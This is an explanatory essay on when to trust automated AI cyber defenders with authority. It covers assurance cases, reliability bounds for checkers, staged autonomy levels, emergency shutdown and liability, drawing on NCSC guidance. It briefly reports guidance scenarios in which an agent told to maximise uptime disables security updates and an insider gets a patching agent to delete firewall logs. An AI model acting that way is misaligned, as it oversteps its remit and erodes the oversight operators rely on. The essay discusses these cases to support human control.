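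They also want world models to be cautious where feasible, allowing for more than can really happen. But a very cautious model may leave nothing to prove. If engineers ask a design program for a warehouse robot that never touches a wall, and do not specify that walls stay still, the program may report that no such robot is possible. If a network model allows any machine to fail at any moment, no defender can keep the payroll service reachable. The dispute is largely about whether a model can be cautious enough to trust and still specific enough to prove something useful.

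The answer depends on what the proof is about. Dickson gives the example of proving that a DNA synthesiser can't make anything harmful. He says this would require simulating human bodies, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Firewall rules are much more like the lander's software, because people wrote them and engineers can read all of them. Dickson considers proofs about code worthwhile, and Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, broadly supports using AI to build verified software, although he does not see it as a substitute for other work on AI safety. Their objections apply more strongly to a claim that a defender will never harm the company, because proving it would require a model of the staff, the attackers and the business.

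Even a sound proof may be about a different copy of the software from the one in use. Dickson points out that someone who uses an AI product over the internet can't confirm that a proof matches the system at the other end. An operator who rents a defender hosted by its vendor has this problem, but one who installs it locally can at least compare the software's hash with the one named in the proof.

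When a guarantee is conditional, the operator should monitor the assumptions in its proof. The proof about the payroll service, for example, assumes that the service is still at 10.0.2.15, and a monitor can check this every minute. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a supporter's reply to Dickson and others, calls runtime monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee. That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but the payroll guarantee depends on the service's address staying the same.

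## From evidence to delegated authority

An operator who has a proof with known assumptions, some trial results and a year of logs must still decide what the defender may do alone. Safety engineers organise such evidence in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it and the known doubts about it.

### An assurance case for isolating laptops

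Engineers start with a claim that is specific enough to be wrong. They break it into smaller claims until each can rest directly on evidence, such as a proof or a set of records. They also write down the argument for why the smaller claims together establish the larger one. Finally, they record *defeaters*, doubts that would undermine the case if justified. A doubt stays open until somebody answers it with more evidence or accepts it in writing as a risk.

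An operator may want to let an automated defender isolate, without approval, any laptop issued to office staff. This is justified if *q*, the probability that an alert is true, exceeds *C*/(*C* + *D*), where *C* is the harm done by isolating a laptop after a false alert and *D* is the harm prevented by isolating one after a true alert. The operator therefore needs estimates of *q*, *C* and *D*, and a reason to believe that the defender will isolate nothing else.

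| Smaller claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The defender can isolate only office laptops | A solver's proof about the permission rules | The inventory may list a server as a laptop |
| 60% of the alerts are true (*q*) | Investigation of 150 recent alerts | An intruder may forge alerts |
| Acting at once prevents damage worth 1,000 (*D*) | Staged attacks on a test network, with and without a 20-minute wait for an analyst | Real intruders may be slower |
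| A needless isolation costs 100 (*C*) | 30 drills in which IT staff reconnected a laptop within 15 minutes | Every drill took place in the office |

On these figures *q* has to exceed only 100/1,100, or about 9 per cent, so the claim has a wide margin. It would still hold if forged alerts halved *q* to 30 per cent. It would also hold if *q* stayed at 60 per cent and slower intruders reduced *D* to 200, which would raise the required *q* to 33 per cent. Errors in the inventory are more serious, because isolating a server could cost far more than 100, but the IT department can look for them by comparing the inventory with a network scan.

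The doubt about the drills defeats the claim. An isolated laptop has no internet connection, so IT staff can't repair it remotely, and an employee who works from home has to send it back. If that takes two days and costs 3,000, the required *q* rises to 75 per cent, above the estimated 60. The defender should therefore wait for approval for those laptops, however good the proof about the permission rules is. The operator could narrow the claim to laptops connected to the office network, or engineers could change the isolation to leave open one channel to the IT department and then repeat the drills with laptops at home.

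### How much a proof should raise confidence

The proof in the first row of the table concerns a checker that refuses forbidden orders. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012), Bev Littlewood and John Rushby worked out how to combine such a proof with a failure rate. They consider a complex component that sometimes fails, backed up by one so simple that it may have no faults.

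Suppose that one in 100 of the main defender's actions is an order to isolate a server, which the checker should refuse. Multiplying that rate by the rate at which the checker misses forbidden orders can underestimate how many get through, because two programs often fail on the same difficult inputs. If confusing inventory entries cause both the defender's mistakes and the checker's, the checker may miss every forbidden order.

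Littlewood and Rushby instead use the probability that the checker is *imperfect*, meaning that there is at least one forbidden order it would let through. An uncaught failure requires the defender to fail on this action and the checker to be imperfect. If the chance of imperfection is 1 in 50, the chance of an uncaught failure is at most

1/100 × 1/50 = 1/5,000.

Multiplying the two probabilities is valid because imperfection is a property of the checker as a whole and does not depend on the current action. If an operator knows that the defender fails on one action in 100, learning that the checker contains a flaw gives the operator no reason to change that rate. The product is an upper bound because an imperfect checker may still catch most mistakes.

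A proof should therefore raise a rational operator's confidence by lowering the chance of imperfection. If the operator would put that chance at 1 in 5 after ordinary testing and at 1 in 50 after the proof, the bound falls from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000. It shouldn't fall to zero, because gaps can remain between a proof and a running system. By the 3/*n* bound, it would take about 15,000 runs without a failure to support the 1 in 5,000 figure through trials alone.

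The calculation holds only if the checker sees every order and can stop it, and if refusing an order is safe. The failure rate must also be right for the actions that arise in service. An attacker who can make the defender fail at will raises the defender's failure rate to 1, and the bound is then only 1 in 50. Most importantly, the bound covers only the failures that the checker is meant to catch. A checker that protects servers does not stop the defender from needlessly isolating a healthy laptop. Littlewood and Rushby separately analyse the harm that a checker does by intervening when it should not, which here would mean refusing an isolation that the company needed.

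An average failure rate per action also hides how the failures would be distributed. At 10,000 actions a year, a rate of 1 in 5,000 gives an average of two uncaught failures a year. That average combines a 98 per cent chance that the checker is perfect and there will never be any with a 2 per cent chance that it has a flaw, which could let through about 100 a year.

Nobody knows either figure exactly, and uncertainty about them can weaken the bound. Suppose the operator thinks the vendor's engineers are equally likely to be careful or careless. The two figures are 0.2 and 0.4 per cent if the engineers are careful, and 1.8 and 3.6 per cent if they are careless. The averages are still 1 in 100 and 1 in 50, but the average of the products is about 1 in 3,000, because the two figures tend to be high together.

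Littlewood and Rushby suggest a cautious way to handle this. The operator estimates the probability *s* of a shared problem that would make both components fail, assumes the worst in that case, and treats the remaining doubts as independent. The bound becomes

*s* + (1 − *s*) × 1/5,000.

If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that both programs rely on a badly wrong inventory, the bound is about 1 in 830. Most of the remaining risk then comes from the inventory, so further work on the proof would reduce the risk only slightly.

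### Track record and present ability

Failure rates describe past behaviour, and people disagree about how much that behaviour should count towards trust. Kott expects users to trust an agent only gradually, by watching it through many events and working out what it did and why. He says designers can help by having the agent report what it is doing, how it decided and what information it used.

In *Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B*, Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah (2023) argue that a good history is not enough to justify trust. Their example is a self-driving delivery vehicle that has succeeded before but now has a low battery. They define *actual trust* by present state, so one agent trusts another with a task only if it can verify that the other is currently able to do the task and committed to doing it. Similarly, a defender that has correctly isolated 500 laptops may be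 unable to isolate the next one because its password for the management system has expired. Commitment is a separate condition because the defender may be able to isolate the laptop but busy with another incident.

Event-B is a formal method in which engineers start with a simple model and add detail in steps, proving at each step that the new version is consistent with the previous one. A model consists of variables, which describe its state, and events, which change the variables. An event can happen only when its *guards*, or conditions, are true. An *invariant* is a statement that must hold in every state.

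The main event in Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah's model records that agent *i* trusts a group of agents *j* with task *t*. They build up its guards in three versions:

1. The group *j* is able to do *t*.
2. In addition, *i* knows what *j* can do.
3. In addition, *j* has publicly committed itself to doing *t* for *i*.

The two invariants are that no agent trusts itself with a task and that every agent always has somebody it can trust with each task. A tool called Rodin proved automatically that the event preserves both.

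These proofs show that the model keeps its records of trust consistently. They do not establish whether a battery is charged or a password is valid, because the model takes abilities, knowledge and commitments as given. The published part of the model has an event that adds trust but none that removes it, so a record of trust would remain after the battery ran down. An operator would need another event to cancel it. Real systems can have a similar fault. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that if software checks an agent's permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an outdated approval.

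The second invariant would also be risky in a company. If the defender loses its password and nobody else can isolate laptops, the invariant is false. Keeping it true requires training people to isolate laptops too.

Kott is mostly concerned with a different uncertainty from Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah. A record of investigated alerts provides evidence about *q* that inspecting the defender's present state can't. But the record would not reveal the expired password, and it loses value when the vendor updates the software or attackers change their methods. It makes sense to verify the defender's present ability before every action and to use the record when deciding how much authority to grant.

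Neither account settles how people actually come to trust a system. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard (2024), in *Trust equals less death*, interviewed ten people with defence and security experience and found three attitudes. Some trusted a system completely, some adjusted their trust as they worked with it, and some trusted it only as far as they could control it. Junior staff trained to follow orders tended towards complete trust, and pilots towards control. One interviewee described the attitude in the chain of command as "I trust something because I'm told to." Ten interviews can't show how common each attitude is, and Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard call their scheme illustrative.

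They also identify a more general problem, which is that sociologists understand trust as uncertain and constantly changing, whereas formal verification requires a fixed, precise specification. The same proof might mean little to a pilot who wants a way to take over, and add nothing for a soldier who already trusts the system because of orders. Engineers can specify what an automated defender is permitted to do but not how much its operators will trust it, so the permissions need regular review as the operators gain experience.

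### Official guidance on defensive agents

In September 2026 Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published *One does not simply defend agentically*, which includes a framework for ranking defensive actions by risk. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) lists the framework's five criteria as reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. All five concern what an action might do to the organisation, so they help mainly with *C*.

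Chismon argues that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker gets a clear signal when an exploit works, but defensive work often has no such signal. A failed attack may do the attacker little harm, whereas a bad patch can take down a company's VPN. He recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat intelligence for analysts. ITPro adds that the lowest-risk tasks often involve advising a person without changing any system.

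He also calls for research into proving that supposedly low-risk actions really are low-risk. One of the two examples ITPro reports is using AI to analyse traffic logs and show conclusively that an organisation knows every route by which clients connect. Logs alone can't show this, because they contain only the routes that clients have used. Router and firewall configurations would show which other routes are possible.

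The other example is using AI to show exactly which network calls a program could ever make. Formal analysis can produce a list guaranteed to include every such call, but the list will often contain calls the program never makes. If the program reads an address from a file that can change, the list may have to include every address. Blocking everything outside the list would then not harm the program, but it would also block nothing.

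The five countries' joint guidance of May 2026, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, is stricter. It recommends using agents based on language models only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that installs patches and can write to any file. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs. In another example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts.

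According to Information Security Buzz, the NCSC wants companies to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency until standards and security tools improve. But ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* describes a more ambitious long-term plan for a national defence system whose agents would make significant changes in real time, with the authorisation of each system's owner. The plan and the guidance are compatible if the guidance applies to current technology, and Martin reports that Chismon thinks agentic defence is not yet ready to be relied on.

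### From gathering logs to shutting down a server

The table ranks eight actions roughly by how much harm a mistake could do. The last column shows what comes from a source, and everything else is inferred.

| Action | Can it be undone? | Reach | Evidence needed to act without approval | Taken from a source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather logs | Nothing to undo, unless private data leaks | The machines it reads | Proof that the account can only read, and only relevant data | Kott calls gathering information benign |
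| Summarise threat reports | Yes, by correcting the summary | The analysts who read it | Regular comparison of a sample with the originals | Low-risk use, as Martin reports |
| Isolate an office laptop | Within minutes in the office, days elsewhere | Usually one employee | The assurance case above | None |
| Block a known malicious domain | Within minutes, once noticed | Every machine | Check against a list of required services; record of wrong blocks | The NCSC plans to automate it, as ITPro reports |
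| Change a firewall rule | Usually quickly, once noticed | Possibly every service | Solver check before the change; tested way to reverse it | A bad rule can break a business function, as Martin reports |
| Patch the VPN server | Sometimes | All remote staff | Tests on a copy, then staged release; otherwise approval | A bad patch can take down the VPN, as Martin reports |
| Delete files | Only from a backup, if one exists | Everyone who uses them | Tested restoration from backup; otherwise approval | *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents*, a practitioner's guide, gives the limit on recovery |
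| Shut down a production server | A restart may take hours and lose unfinished work | Everyone who depends on it | Approval, except in emergencies agreed beforehand | None |

The order can change with circumstances. Isolating the laptop that runs this month's payroll may do more harm than deleting an old folder with a good backup. Engineers can also move an action up the table by making it easier to reverse. *Tips for Leaders* gives the example of having the AI disable unused firewall rules instead of deleting them.

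The exception in the last row is needed because waiting can be worse than acting. If ransomware is encrypting the production server, shutting it down may save the data that is not yet encrypted. The company can decide in advance which signs of encryption would justify a shutdown, so that nobody has to debate it during an attack.

### Granting authority in stages

Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, describes interim NCSC guidance from August 2026 that starts with how much autonomy an agent needs, before any technical control. *Tips for Leaders* sets out five levels, which an operator can apply separately to each kind of action:

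- manual, where a person does the work;
- advisory, where the AI drafts and a person acts;
- supervised, where the AI acts after approval;
- conditional, where it acts alone within set limits and a person handles the exceptions;
- independent, where it acts and a person audits.

The laptop defender could begin at the supervised level. Each proposed isolation would then provide evidence about *q* at little risk, as long as somebody examined the laptop afterwards. The analysts' approvals would be poor evidence by themselves, because people tend to agree with a machine's verdict. *Tips for Leaders* recommends having someone recheck a sample. The operator would also need trials on a test network to see what the defender would do if 50 alerts arrived in a minute with nobody to slow it down, since the supervised stage can't show this.

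If the results were good, the operator could move to the conditional level and let the defender isolate up to ten laptops an hour on the office network. Isolating any other laptop would still need approval. A separate checker should enforce these limits, since the NCSC advises against relying solely on a model's built-in safeguards (reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*).

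### When to withdraw authority

An operator should withdraw authority when the evidence for it no longer applies, even if nothing has gone wrong. In the laptop case, the evidence would no longer apply if the vendor replaced the model behind the defender, a monitor found a server listed as a laptop, or the IT department stopped staffing the desk that reconnects machines. Each event would remove support for one of the smaller claims, so a written assurance case makes it easier to notice.

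Mistakes are another reason to reconsider a level, and *Tips for Leaders* suggests setting a threshold for doing so, such as people undoing two of the AI's actions in a quarter. The right number depends on how often the defender acts. If it isolates 100 laptops a quarter and people reverse 1 per cent of isolations on average, chance alone will produce at least two reversals in about 26 per cent of quarters. Two reversals are therefore an acceptable trigger for a review but a poor reason for automatic suspension. A single isolation of a server, however, should suspend the defender at once, because the proof ruled it out.

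The guide also recommends giving every level an expiry date. When the date passes, conditional or independent authority falls back to supervised until the accountable person renews it. This is meant to stop authority from continuing only because nobody has thought about it.

Withdrawing the defender's authority has its own risks. An attacker who knows the threshold could provoke a few false isolations to get the defender suspended just before the real attack. The operator can limit the damage by withdrawing authority for one kind of action at a time, so that the defender can no longer isolate laptops but still blocks known malicious domains. People also have to be ready to take over, and *Tips for Leaders* advises asking when they last did the work without the AI.

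If an intruder may have taken control of the automated defender, the operator has to shut the defender down completely. CIR Magazine reports that the NCSC recommends an emergency shutdown capability for this purpose. The shutdown should work even if the defender doesn't respond to commands, and it shouldn't rely on credentials that the defender can change. Machines that the defender has already isolated will stay offline after it stops, so somebody also has to deal with them.

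### Who answers for a mistaken action

According to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, the May guidance keeps a human accountable for an agent's actions and their consequences. Chismon goes further, according to Martin, and says that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. Nobody can weigh each action of a defender that blocks hundreds of addresses an hour, but a person can weigh a class of actions beforehand. In Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs proposes pre-approving low-risk, reversible actions that have clear owners and a tested way to undo them, and keeping human approval for changes with broad or uncertain effects.

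The person who approves the class should then answer for mistakes within it. *Tips for Leaders* recommends recording that person's job title as well as their name, so that a successor takes over the responsibility.

Other people may share the blame. Donald McFarlane, a board member of Xcape, argues in the same Global Security Mag article that liability should follow control, causation, intent and duty of care. This is his opinion, not current law, but applying it to the laptop case gives sensible results. In that case, the defender isolates a home worker's laptop on payday and the payroll is late. If the operator knew about the doubt over the drills and granted the authority anyway, the operator is mainly responsible. If a contractor connected the defender to the wrong inventory, which showed laptops at home as being in the office, the contractor bears much of the responsibility. If the vendor's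 checker ignored a correctly written rule, the vendor is at fault.

A duty analyst who had 30 seconds to decide and saw only the defender's own description of the alert had little control over the result. Whoever designed the approval step that way is more responsible, even though the analyst is the easiest person to blame, especially if the records show that the analyst clicked "approve".

Investigators can establish any of this only if records connect each action to whoever caused it. In another scenario in the May guidance, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent and acts with the agent's excessive privileges. The audit logs look legitimate because every action appears under the agent's trusted identity. If several automated defenders shared one account, investigators would similarly struggle to tell which one had isolated the laptop and on whose instructions.
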